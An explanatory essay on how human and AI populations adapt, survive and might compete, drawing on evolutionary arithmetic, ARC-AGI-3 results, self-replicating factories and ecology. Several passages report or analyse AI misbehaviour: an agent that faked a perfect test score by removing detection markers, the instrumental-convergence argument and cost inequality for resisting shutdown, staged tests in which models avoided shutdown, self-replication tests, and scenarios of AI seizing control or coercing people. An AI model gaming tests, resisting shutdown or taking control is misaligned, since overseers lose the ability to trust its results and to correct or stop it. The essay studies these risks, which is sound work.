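Lewontin's pollen formula gave the decline of a losing type, and similar arithmetic shows how long a new variant takes to spread. Suppose the variant makes up a share *x* of a population and leaves 1 + *s* successors for every one that a rival leaves. Its odds, *x*/(1 − *x*), then grow by a factor of 1 + *s* in each generation, so the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount every time:

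ln[*x*ₜ/(1 − *x*ₜ)] = ln[*x*₀/(1 − *x*₀)] + *t* ln(1 + *s*)

For the variant to go from 1% of the population to 99%, its odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, which is an increase of 9.19 in the logarithm. With a 1% advantage, each generation adds ln(1.01), or 0.00995, and the change takes about 920 generations. With a 10% advantage it takes about 96. In calendar time, these figures become:

| Length of a generation | 1% advantage | 10% advantage |
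|---|---|---|
| 27 years (humans) | about 25,000 years | about 2,600 years |
| Two months | about 150 years | 16 years |
| One day | two and a half years | about three months |

Genetic evolution would need 25,000 years to establish one modest improvement. That long ago, near the height of the last ice age, everyone on Earth lived by hunting and gathering.

The formula leaves out luck, which matters a great deal while a variant is rare. A new mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of escaping accidental loss in its first generations. The formula also assumes that a variant's advantage shows up within each generation, but a drought-resistant wheat is better only in dry years. Similarly, a program that goes through a new generation every day can quickly evolve to do a daily task faster, but daily selection cannot improve its ability to survive a financial crisis unless someone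 simulates one. Short generations therefore speed up adaptation to frequent events much more than to rare ones.

### Adding learning and search

Lo and Zhao use their model to compare selection with faster routes. The environment changes once: an action that used to succeed 40% of the time now succeeds 60% of the time. One member in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions, and the rest still choose the action 40% of the time. If *p* is the action's true chance of success and *f* is how often the population chooses it, the growth lost in each generation is

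*R* = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)]

At the start, the old behaviour costs about 8% of growth a generation. For small errors, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between *f* and *p*, so halving the gap removes about three quarters of it. Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations to see how many generations it takes to remove 99% of the loss:

| Source of adaptation | What changes in each generation | Generations needed |
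|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | The well-suited lineage gains share | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | The others also close 10% of their gap and pass on the improvement | 22 |
| Selection, inherited learning and self-directed search | Before learning, the others also try a random change that closes up to half the gap | 6.2 |

Selection is slow here mainly because the right behaviour starts out rare. Removing the first 90% of the loss takes 125 of the 145 generations, and for most of that time the well-suited lineage is too small to make much difference. If nobody had the right behaviour to begin with, selection would never produce it, since the model has no mutation. Learning doesn't have to wait for one lineage to replace another, because everyone can improve at once. If everyone closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, about a tenth of the original gap and a hundredth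 of the original loss are left after 22 generations.

These figures depend on the chosen settings. If learners closed less than about 8% of the gap in each generation, selection would be faster in the long run. Trying more random changes has diminishing returns. Choosing from ten instead of one cuts the time only from 6.2 generations to 3.9, because even the best change closes no more than half the gap. The model's assumptions also favor search, because every random change goes in the right direction and an outside evaluator always picks the best one.

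Lo and Zhao then suppose that the evaluator has the wrong target. Learning and search still move the population towards that target just as fast, and more search gets it there sooner. By the evaluator's measure, everything is going well. Their real example comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own programming agents. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it.

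In the model, selection eventually corrects the error because it acts on real results, but this can take a very long time. If the evaluator's target were 0.55 when the correct value was 0.60, the well-suited lineage would gain about half a per cent per generation on the rest. Starting from one in 10,000, it would need around 1,800 generations to make up half the population. An error that small would do little harm in the meantime, but the example shows that a population that adapts quickly can still depend on a slow process to correct its adaptation to the wrong target.

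### What machines have that genes lack

Hendrycks's comparison of human and AI fitness is largely about adaptability. The first advantage he lists for AI systems is speed. Even if processors are only a million times faster than neurons, the lower end of his range, an AI system could do the equivalent of 11 days of human thinking each second. It could also take in thousands of streams of information at once and read every book on a subject. Humans need nine months of pregnancy and about twenty years of care and schooling to produce a working adult, and the child shares only half of each parent's genes. An AI system could make exact copies of itself and change its own code, and Hendrycks thinks it could achieve in hours what might take biological evolution hundreds of thousands of years.

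Processor speed is a poor guide to the speed of thought, since a large language model performs billions of operations for each word it writes. Adapting also takes more than thinking, because a maize crop takes a season to grow and a drug trial takes months, however quickly someone analyses the results. Hendrycks's figures apply best to problems that an AI system can solve entirely inside a computer.

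Another advantage on his list is collective size. People can maintain perhaps 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, whereas AI systems might manage thousands or millions. There is now some evidence for this. Lo and Zhao report that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that about 10,000 of its agents, working in parallel and sharing findings, had proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, finding the solution took 88 hours, and writing it out and verifying it in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, took another 17. Ten thousand human mathematicians could not have coordinated their work so closely. But mathematics suits this approach unusually well, because a proof can be checked without waiting for events in the outside world.

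Müller and colleagues add that AI systems could have advantages in how they evolve. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems will be able to inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on what they acquire during their lives. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes the methods the researchers have in mind. Learned improvements can go back into the weights that the next version starts from. Developers can also attach small modules that carry a particular skill, or merge two models into one.

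AI systems could also take parts from unrelated lineages, as bacteria do, for instance by searching public code for a function they lack. Müller and colleagues also compare this to cancer, which reuses growth programs already present in the patient's genome.

Human culture has long had versions of all these advantages over genes. People can pass on what they acquire, as when a potter discovers a better glaze and teaches it to an apprentice. Inventors look for solutions on purpose. Europeans adopted paper and gunpowder, both Chinese inventions, without having to rediscover them. In Lo and Zhao's terms, human culture belongs in the second row of the table, and science and engineering belong in the third. Genes are the slowest way people adapt, so comparing AI systems with genes alone leaves out the faster ways.

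Machines still have two advantages over human culture. First, copying a model's weights takes minutes and transfers everything the model has learned, whereas every new surgeon has to start from the beginning and train for ten years or more. Second, the machine that does the learning can itself be redesigned. People have improved their schools, libraries and instruments many times, but the brain that uses them has changed very little since the last ice age.

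### The cultural niche

People live in a wider range of habitats than any other large animal, and *The Cultural Niche* (2011), by the anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, attributes this to culture. People survive in the Arctic or the Kalahari because they learn techniques that built up over many generations, often without understanding why they work. The usual explanation is that people are clever enough to work out how to live in these places, but the three anthropologists think no individual is nearly clever enough.

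One of their examples is the British naval expedition that Sir John Franklin led into the Canadian Arctic in 1845. Ice trapped his two ships near King William Island, and all 129 men who remained with the expedition died. Inuit had lived in that area for centuries. Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit, had good equipment, and had a strong reason to learn quickly. But they did not know how to hunt seals through the ice, make proper winter clothing or build snow houses, and they could not invent all these techniques in time.

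Culture can also be lost. In the nineteenth century, an epidemic killed many of the older members of a small Inuit group in north-west Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows and went without both for decades, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. The group was too small and isolated to keep all its knowledge safe. A population of eight billion with libraries is much less vulnerable, though it also relies on many skills that only a few people have.

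The evidence on culture shows that people can adjust to very different conditions within a few generations, with almost no genetic change, when they have time to accumulate techniques or someone to learn from. Franklin's men had neither. If machines changed the environment faster than people could learn to live in it, a long record of coping with slower changes would give little reason to expect people to cope.

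People can also learn from machines. Professional Go players studied the programs that had beaten them and adopted many of their moves. An improvement in machines therefore widens the gap between the two sides only if people cannot understand it or cannot use it themselves. Machines can also acquire human culture. Language models train on much of what people have written down, so they absorb a large part of that culture in a few months. They have less access to what people never write down, such as how a particular machine sounds just before it fails.

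### Identical copies

Perfect copying, which Hendrycks counts as a strength of AI, produces no variation, so whatever defeats one copy is likely to defeat the rest. Hendrycks also cites a theorem by the biologist R. A. Fisher that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation in a population. Farmers plant several varieties so that one disease cannot destroy the whole field, and investors spread their money for the same reason. Hendrycks therefore expects a varied population of AI systems to be more resilient than a uniform one.

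Suppose a new kind of attack has a 1% chance of defeating any given system. With 100 systems that fail independently, one will fail on average, and the chance that all of them fail is practically zero. With 100 identical copies, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all do. A company that runs one copy may see no difference between the two cases. A country can treat one failed system as a routine repair, but if its hospitals, banks and power grid all run on copies of the same system, losing them all at once would be a disaster.

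Something like this has already happened with ordinary software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Uniformity also has an advantage, because a repair that works on one copy works on all of them. Vaccination campaigns never reach everybody, but a software company can update nearly every copy of a program in a day if the copies still work well enough to receive the update. Identical copies therefore recover well when someone finds a fault in time, but they are bad at surviving sudden faults. Developers could reduce this danger by using several independently built systems, which costs more than copying the best one. Customising a model for different users produces some variety, as Hendrycks expects,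 but products built on the same model can still share its faults.

Humans are very uniform compared with other apes, and a new virus can infect people everywhere. But their immune systems, habits, diets and locations differ. Even the Black Death, which killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population, left many people alive in most places.

### Learning after deployment

A person can learn from a mistake and do the job better the next day. Most language models cannot improve this way, because their developers fix the weights before release and conversations with users do not change them. A deployed model can use the text in its context, and many systems now keep written notes from one session to the next. These notes are useful, but they are more like a record of events than like practice. To change the model itself, developers have to train it again, and training on new material can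 damage what it already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The Lamarckian inheritance that Müller and colleagues describe is therefore technically possible, but it usually happens when a company decides to retrain a model, rather than automatically through the model's experience.

AI systems have become much better at learning within a single task during 2026. The clearest measure is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March. The games come with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 environments.

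The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation takes the number of actions that the second-best of ten first-time human players needed, divides it by the number the AI system needed, and squares the result. If the person took 10 actions and the system took 100, the system gets 1%. A system gets no extra credit for beating the human. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that a system solved 60% of the games, and a typical human player would score less than 100%.

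The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37% at ARC-AGI-3's release, and ARC Prize's revised results in April put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, when the previous record was 7.8%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It also reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. By autumn, the claim that AI systems could not learn in unfamiliar surroundings was no longer tenable.

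Much of the remaining difference comes from memory. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. A second harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9%. At medium reasoning effort, switching to the second harness raised Astra's score from 38.6% to 98.4%, far more than extra effort did on the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect with an earlier model. OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but ARC Prize ran both of Astra's tests itself.

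Even so, this memory covers only a single game. Neither harness changes the model's weights, so what Astra works out in one game does not make it better at the next. The games also have fixed rules, and a wrong move adds only a few extra actions. In many real changes, such as a new disease or a failed harvest, some mistakes are fatal and conditions keep shifting while people are still learning.

It is also hard to tell how unfamiliar the games still are. Opus 5 came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so its developers could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nobody has shown that they did. The Decoder compares Opus 5's result with its score on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. When one game combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. In an earlier test, Opus 4.6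 with hand-made supporting software scored 97.1% on an environment the software's makers knew and 0% on one they did not.

The comparison with people is also uneven. ARC-AGI-3 tests individual learning, the first of the four routes. Neither the human players nor the models had instructions, but the humans had to work alone, while the models had already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. A fairer test of how the two populations cope with change would run for years and let the people talk to one another.

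## Survival: the means and the drive

A population can cope with change over centuries only if it survives that long, which requires means such as energy, repairs and replacements. It usually also requires a drive to persist, because the population has to use those means. Humans currently have both. Machines get their means from people, and writers disagree about whether machines have a drive to persist or would acquire one.

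### What bodies and machines run on

A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. *AI industrial takeoff*, a 2026 series by the physicist Damon Binder, assumes about 1,000 watts for a humanoid robot and 12,000 for a server with eight AI chips. Binder uses a rough estimate that a thirtieth of such a server could match a human brain. A robot with that much computing power would need about 1,400 watts, 14 times as much as a person. But it could work around the clock, while a person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so it would use only about three times as much energy per hour of work. The brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way, so these ratios are rough.

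How far each side can cut its energy use matters more. Counting all fuel and electricity, the average American uses nearly 10,000 watts, about a hundred times what the body needs. People could lose almost all of this and stay alive if they still had food, water and warmth, but a server can't run on a hundredth of its normal power.

Human bodies also repair and replace themselves. A cut finger heals without spare parts, and a pregnant woman builds a baby out of ordinary food. People depend on other species for vitamin C and nine of the amino acids in their proteins, which their bodies cannot make. But those species reproduce by themselves, and farmers fed whole societies on them for thousands of years before anyone built a factory. Machines depend on parts such as chips and motors, which do not reproduce and have to be manufactured.

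### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself even in principle. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 study, lists the usual objections. One is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. For example, a car factory can make cars, but no number of cars can make a car factory. Another is that the machine would need a complete description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

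Von Neumann avoided this regress by using the description twice. His design has four parts:

1. a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it;
2. a copier, which duplicates descriptions without interpreting them;
3. a controller, which runs the constructor and then the copier, puts the copied description into the new machine and switches it on;
4. a description of the constructor, copier and controller.

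The copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, much as a person can photocopy a recipe in a language they can't read, so the description doesn't have to describe itself. Von Neumann worked this out before biologists knew the structure of DNA. Cells turned out to use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to build proteins and copying it when they divide.

*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that von Neumann was looking for the least complexity that would allow machines to evolve. Copying alone was not enough, since crystals reproduce their own structure without becoming more complex. In his design, an error in a machine's description produces a different offspring, which passes the difference on. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of plans for self-reproducing machines, adds that he also wanted them to do useful work. The description could therefore include a part that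 plays no role in the copying, such as a lathe. An error in the description of the lathe might lead to a better lathe, while an error in the description of the constructor would usually leave the offspring sterile.

Von Neumann first described a self-reproducing machine informally, as one that moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, picking them up one at a time and throwing back those it doesn't need. For a rigorous version, he turned the machine into a pattern on an infinite grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He proved that such a pattern can reproduce itself, so the idea of a self-reproducing machine contains no contradiction. The proof doesn't show what resources a physical machine would need to copy itself, because the pattern can use squares without having to obtain them.

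In practice, how hard it is for a machine to reproduce depends on which parts it finds ready-made. If those parts are complex enough, reproduction becomes trivial. NASA's team gave the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot. AI software that copies itself onto another computer similarly relies on a machine that is already built. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that success rates in its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, though only in controlled settings.

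### The factory on the Moon

Starting from rock and sunlight is far harder. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes how a NASA working group in 1979 compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, both beginning with 100 tons of machinery from Earth. The job would take 6,000 years if the machinery only made solar cells, but less than 20 if it could also make more machinery. Thirteen doublings turn one factory into 8,192, which can do 6,000 factory-years of work in about nine months, so doubling every 17 months would be fast enough to finish within 20 years.

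The following summer, a NASA team studied whether engineers could build such a factory. Much of their work was on closure, the factory's ability to supply all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs to operate. They proposed to list what the factory lacked, add equipment to make it, and then check what the new equipment needed. For example, a motor needs bearings, and making bearings requires a grinding machine. The grinding machine needs a motor, which the factory already makes, and an abrasive wheel, which it might not make.

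A self-replicating factory gains little independence until it can make almost all of its own parts. If a 100-ton factory can make 96% of its own mass, each copy still needs four tons of imports from Earth, mostly chips and precision parts. After ten doublings, the 1,023 new factories have used more than 4,000 tons of imports. If the shipments stop, growth stops, and the existing factories fail as their imported parts wear out.

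NASA chose not to fund the project after its administrator, Robert Frosch, left in 1981. *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, a later proposal, is more gradual. It would land as little as 12 tons of equipment over about 20 years. People on Earth would operate the first machines by remote control, and these machines would make a growing share of the next ones until closure was complete. By then the Moon would have between 156 and 40,000 tons of equipment, depending on the scenario.

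### Doing without people on Earth

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, applies much the same test to the whole AI industry. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. She asks when AI systems, with their chips, robots and power stations, could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died. They would have to repair buildings and power lines, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. In the long run they would also need substitutes for materials that ran out and ways to cope with their own pollution. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to do all this within ten years.

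The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with Cotra in a published conversation (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He points out that a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. He also allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots. Cotra's arithmetic gives a similar timescale. If companies made 10,000 robots this year and doubled production annually, they would make 100 million a year after about 13 years. But she thinks today's robots mainly lack good enough minds, so those 13 years may already have started. Lee thinks their hands and joints aren't good enough either.

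Lee's other example is the chip industry. He thinks that if all its employees vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of a few thousand people. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. This is a good answer if automation is gradual and the experts are still around to teach, but it works less well after a sudden disaster.

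A more lasting obstacle is that companies aim for cheap production rather than closure. Lee expects them to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and pay a person to do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or fixing it when it breaks. These remaining tasks are scattered across mines, forests and crawl spaces around the world. Cotra's forecast depends on general-purpose robots becoming cheap enough to take them over. She also thinks AI systems might find a shorter route by building tiny, bacteria-like machines that copy themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Bacteria show that a self-reproducing factory can be very small, but nobody knows how to design one that also runs an AI system.

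Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the supply chain and track this number as it falls. If the number reached a few thousand, AI systems could perhaps get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers, long before they could do without people completely.

### Growth without durability

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast an economy could grow once machines do all the work. He uses another of von Neumann's ideas, the highest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. Suppose that each year, a dollar's worth of machinery produces 90 cents' worth of new machinery and a tenth of the stock wears out. The stock then grows 80% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in a little over ten months. Binder applies the calculation to 402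 American industries, using official figures on what each buys from the others, and finds that output could double roughly every year. If people consumed half of that output, doubling would take about 20 months.

He does not expect this to happen at once. The world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them, and he estimates that the first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years. One reader of *AI industrial takeoff* suggested that chip factories would slow growth further because they are complex and slow to build. Binder answered that chip factories make up only a small part of the machinery an economy needs.

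The calculation assumes full automation, so it shows how quickly a closed machine economy could expand, but not whether one could be built. Binder also considers an economy in which humans still have to do one task in 20. He says production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could help with that one. This is a reasonable point about growth, but the remaining task matters much more for survival, because even a very large economy would fail without the people who did it.

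Rapid growth also discourages durability. Binder told an interviewer for Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* that a fast-growing economy would be better served by cheap, disposable infrastructure. At a growth rate of 80% a year, output five years from now is worth less than 2% as much as output today, because machinery made today would have multiplied more than fiftyfold by then. There would be little reason to build a factory that lasts 50 years. The fastest-growing machine economy might therefore fall apart soon after any interruption.

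### The human record

Humans have a long record of surviving without help. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to estimate the risk from natural causes such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and diseases. If the annual risk of extinction is a constant *μ*, the probability of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With an annual risk of one in 87,000, a species would have only a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is probably lower. With a risk of one in 14,000, the chance would be about one in a million, which practically rules out anything higher.

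A longer record gives a tighter limit. The last column of this table applies their formula to the future:

| Record of survival | Likely upper limit on annual risk | Near-certain upper limit | Chance of another 200,000 years at the likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (early modern humans) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 10% |
| 315,000 years (older fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 22,800 | 23% |
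| 588,000 years (split from Neanderthals) | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 42,600 | 46% |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 79% |

These limits are very reassuring for the next century but less so for the next 200,000 years. Since they are upper limits, the real prospects are probably better than the last column suggests.

Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record might just reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to develop science. If extinction were very likely, the few species that reached science would mostly have done so unusually fast, and their scientists would find that their species had a short history, whereas ours has a long one. In their simplest model, this bias never raises the limits by more than a factor of two. It becomes serious only if science always takes a fixed time close to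 200,000 years, which they consider implausible because history depends so much on chance.

Estimates of natural extinction risk, based on how long humans have survived, suggest that humans would probably be around for a very long contest if nature were the only other threat. These estimates leave out dangers that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear war and competition with machines. The same formula gives almost no information about machines. Companies have made silicon chips for about 65 years, which is only long enough to make annual risks above roughly one in 28 unlikely, and people maintained the industry for that whole time.

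### Blackout, plague and deep space

A severe solar storm or a war could cut off electricity across continents for months. Water pumps, refrigerators and fuel stations would stop working, and a great many people might die, because the farming and transport that support eight billion people depend on electricity. But humanity would almost certainly survive. More than a billion people were alive before the first public power stations opened in the 1880s, and about 700 million still have no electricity at home.

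In a blackout, data centres typically have enough diesel for a few days, after which every AI system in the affected area would stop running. But a server can often start again after a year without power, and magnetic tape can preserve a model's weights for decades, whereas a person without water dies within days. Machines could therefore survive a long blackout, but at present they would need people to restore the power, since robots cannot yet repair a grid.

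For now, a terrible pandemic would probably threaten the machines' survival more than humanity's, even though a biological virus cannot infect a chip. If a disease killed 99% of people, about 80 million would be left, roughly as many as lived on Earth three thousand years ago. *Extinction of the human species* notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the different environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Scattered farmers and fishing communities could carry on. The chip industry could hardly do so with one in a hundred of its specialists, no customers and a failing grid, and the existing machines would wear out over the following years. If AI ever became self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, however, the machines would keep running even after a plague that killed every human.

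Humans have a closure problem of their own in deep space, because they rely on other species on Earth to renew their air and food. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona with its own farm, ocean and small rainforest. Over the next 16 months the oxygen level fell from 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in. Astronauts on the International Space Station still depend on regular deliveries from Earth.

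Machines need no air or food, and they tolerate cold and long periods without power. Voyager 1, a probe launched in 1977, was still sending back data from beyond the planets more than 45 years later. But its nuclear power source weakens every year, nobody can replace it, and the probe cannot copy itself. Some machines can already outlast any crew in space, but a population of machines would still need something like NASA's proposed lunar factory. If engineers built one, machines could spread to places where people would struggle to follow.

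### Where a will to live comes from

Having the means to survive does not give a machine a reason to use them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that machines needn't have one. Animals have a survival instinct because they evolved by natural selection, and AI systems did not. According to a passage that Boudry and Friederich discuss, "In AI, intelligence and survival are decoupled," so people can give an intelligent machine whatever goals they like.

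Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a fuller biological account. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own components and dies if this stops. Organisms that did nothing about threats left few descendants, and the rest evolved internal mechanisms that reject a dangerous action before it can do harm. Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls these mechanisms vicarious selectors. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. Pain, thirst and fear work in a similar way.

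Heylighen says AI systems have no such history. They produce answers for people and take their goals from users. If the electricity fails, an AI system stops and does nothing to restore it. Like Boudry and Friederich, he thinks selection by users favours submissive systems over power-hungry ones.

The human drive is less reliable than this contrast suggests. Vicarious selectors are only proxies for fitness and can fail, as in Heylighen's example of an animal that eats a sweet but poisonous fruit. Contraception has exposed a much larger failure. People evolved a desire for sex and a love of the children they have, but no fixed wish to have as many descendants as possible. About two thirds of humanity now live in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number that keeps a population stable. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is a third smaller than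 the one before. Humans therefore have a strong drive to stay alive as individuals but a weaker one to keep up their numbers.

### Surviving in order to do something else

Heylighen explains well why animals want to live, but the drive to survive may have sources other than natural selection. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to persist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." For similar reasons, such a system would usually want more resources and resist changes to its goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

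A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. Suppose a system values finishing its task at *V* and has a probability *q* of finishing if it stays on. It expects someone to switch it off beforehand with probability *p*, and preventing this would cost it *c*. It does better by preventing the shutdown if

*pqV* > *c*

If *V* is 100, *q* is 90% and *p* is 10%, preventing shutdown is worthwhile whenever *c* is below 9. The calculation involves no fear of death or wish to live. Developers could avoid the problem by training a system to give great weight to obeying a shutdown order, which makes *c* very large, or by keeping tasks so short that *p* is tiny. If a replacement would finish the task equally well, the system loses nothing by being switched off, so the argument gives it more reason to preserve its goal than to preserve itself.

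Boudry says in Quillette that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He points out that real chess programs never gained a will to live. This counterexample is closely relevant because Omohundro began his paper with a chess-playing robot that would resist being switched off unless its designers took special precautions.

Chess programs develop instrumental goals within the game. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Nobody told it that a queen was valuable, but it learned to protect its queen because players who lose one usually lose the game. It had no way to learn to protect its power supply, because no chess move could do that. So chess programs refute the idea that skill alone produces a will to live, but they are weaker evidence about how an AI agent with the password to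 its own server would behave.

Heylighen also objects that real situations involve too many interacting variables for any computer to work out the value of every possible outcome. He concludes that a machine could not pursue a goal as relentlessly as the theory of instrumental convergence assumes. This may rule out a perfect maximiser, but Omohundro's argument requires only rough foresight. People can't do the full calculation either, but they still know that they will miss an appointment if a bus hits them.

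### Training and selection for persistence

Training could produce a similar tendency without any foresight. Heylighen himself describes reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats what earned it a reward, as a faster version of evolutionary trial and error. If developers train an agent on tasks that last for days and give it no reward when it crashes halfway, training will strengthen habits such as restarting failed processes and keeping backups. These habits are useful, but some would also make the agent harder to stop. A user's ordinary request can have the same effect, because an agent that has to keep a website running for a year also has to keep itself running.

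Language models may also pick up a drive to survive from what people have written. Heylighen says they absorb human values from text, and human writing is full of people who don't want to die. A model that learned to imitate that wish to live might act on it when operating a computer, even if it felt nothing. In staged tests, researchers have seen some models try to avoid being shut down or replaced, though results vary a lot with the model and its instructions.

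In ecosystem selection, where nobody sets the criteria, systems that persist would become more common, whatever makes them persist. Selection can work without reasoning or training on human text, as it does in viruses. But it takes many generations of copying, whereas a single system could follow Omohundro's reasoning at its first opportunity.

Some software persists without any drive to survive. Banks still run programs written in the 1970s in COBOL, an early programming language, because replacing them is expensive and risky. An AI system that handled a country's payments or hospital records could become just as hard to remove, even if it never resisted.

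Boudry and Friederich want AI systems to have no self-preservation instinct at all. Such an instinct is hard to breed out of animals. After thousands of years of breeding for docility, cattle and sheep still struggle when people try to slaughter them. AI developers have an easier task because their systems did not inherit the instinct from wild ancestors, so developers mainly have to avoid creating it.

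If they fail, the order of events will matter. A system that had a reason to persist but couldn't sustain itself would have a reason to keep its human suppliers alive and working, much as Butler expected of his machines. Cotra argues that AI systems that wanted to kill everyone would destroy themselves too if they did it too early. She doesn't think this dependence protects people much, because AI systems could take control while they still relied on human labour, or persuade and coerce people into building what they lacked.

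## When one population displaces another

A machine population that ran its own mines, factories and power stations would not need people, but it would still need energy, land and materials. If it used them more effectively than people did, people could disappear without anyone attacking them. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, and they have worked out fairly exactly when it happens and when both populations survive.

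### Two species in one tube

*The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) sums up the idea as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." Hardin meant populations that do not interbreed, live in the same territory and share exactly the same niche, meaning the resources and conditions a population depends on. If one multiplies even slightly faster, it eventually replaces the other. Hardin compared them to the only two depositors at a bank that pays one 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half, in proportion to what each owns. The depositor with the better rate eventually has all the money, though going from half of it to 99% would take about 47,000 years.

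In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause describes one population displacing another in test tubes. He used two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature that eats bacteria. Each tube held five cubic centimetres of salt solution and started with 20 animals of one species, or 20 of each. Every day he spun the tube in a centrifuge, drew off the old liquid and added a fixed amount of fresh bacteria. He also removed a tenth of the contents each day, counted the animals in it and destroyed the sample.

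The two species differ in size, so Gause measured their populations by volume. Grown alone on the same food, *P. aurelia* reached 105 units and *P. caudatum* reached 64. In a shared tube, both grew for five days, *P. aurelia* to about 65 units and *P. caudatum* to about 25. Since one unit of *P. caudatum* ate as much as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*, the mixed population was now eating as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia* would, which was all the available food. *P. caudatum* then dwindled and eventually disappeared.

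By Gause's figures, *P. aurelia* won partly because it ate less and partly because it multiplied about 40% faster. Once the two species had taken up all the food, neither could grow, and they could have stayed in almost any proportion. But Gause's daily sampling removed a tenth of each species, which freed some food, and the faster-growing *P. aurelia* took more than its share each time.

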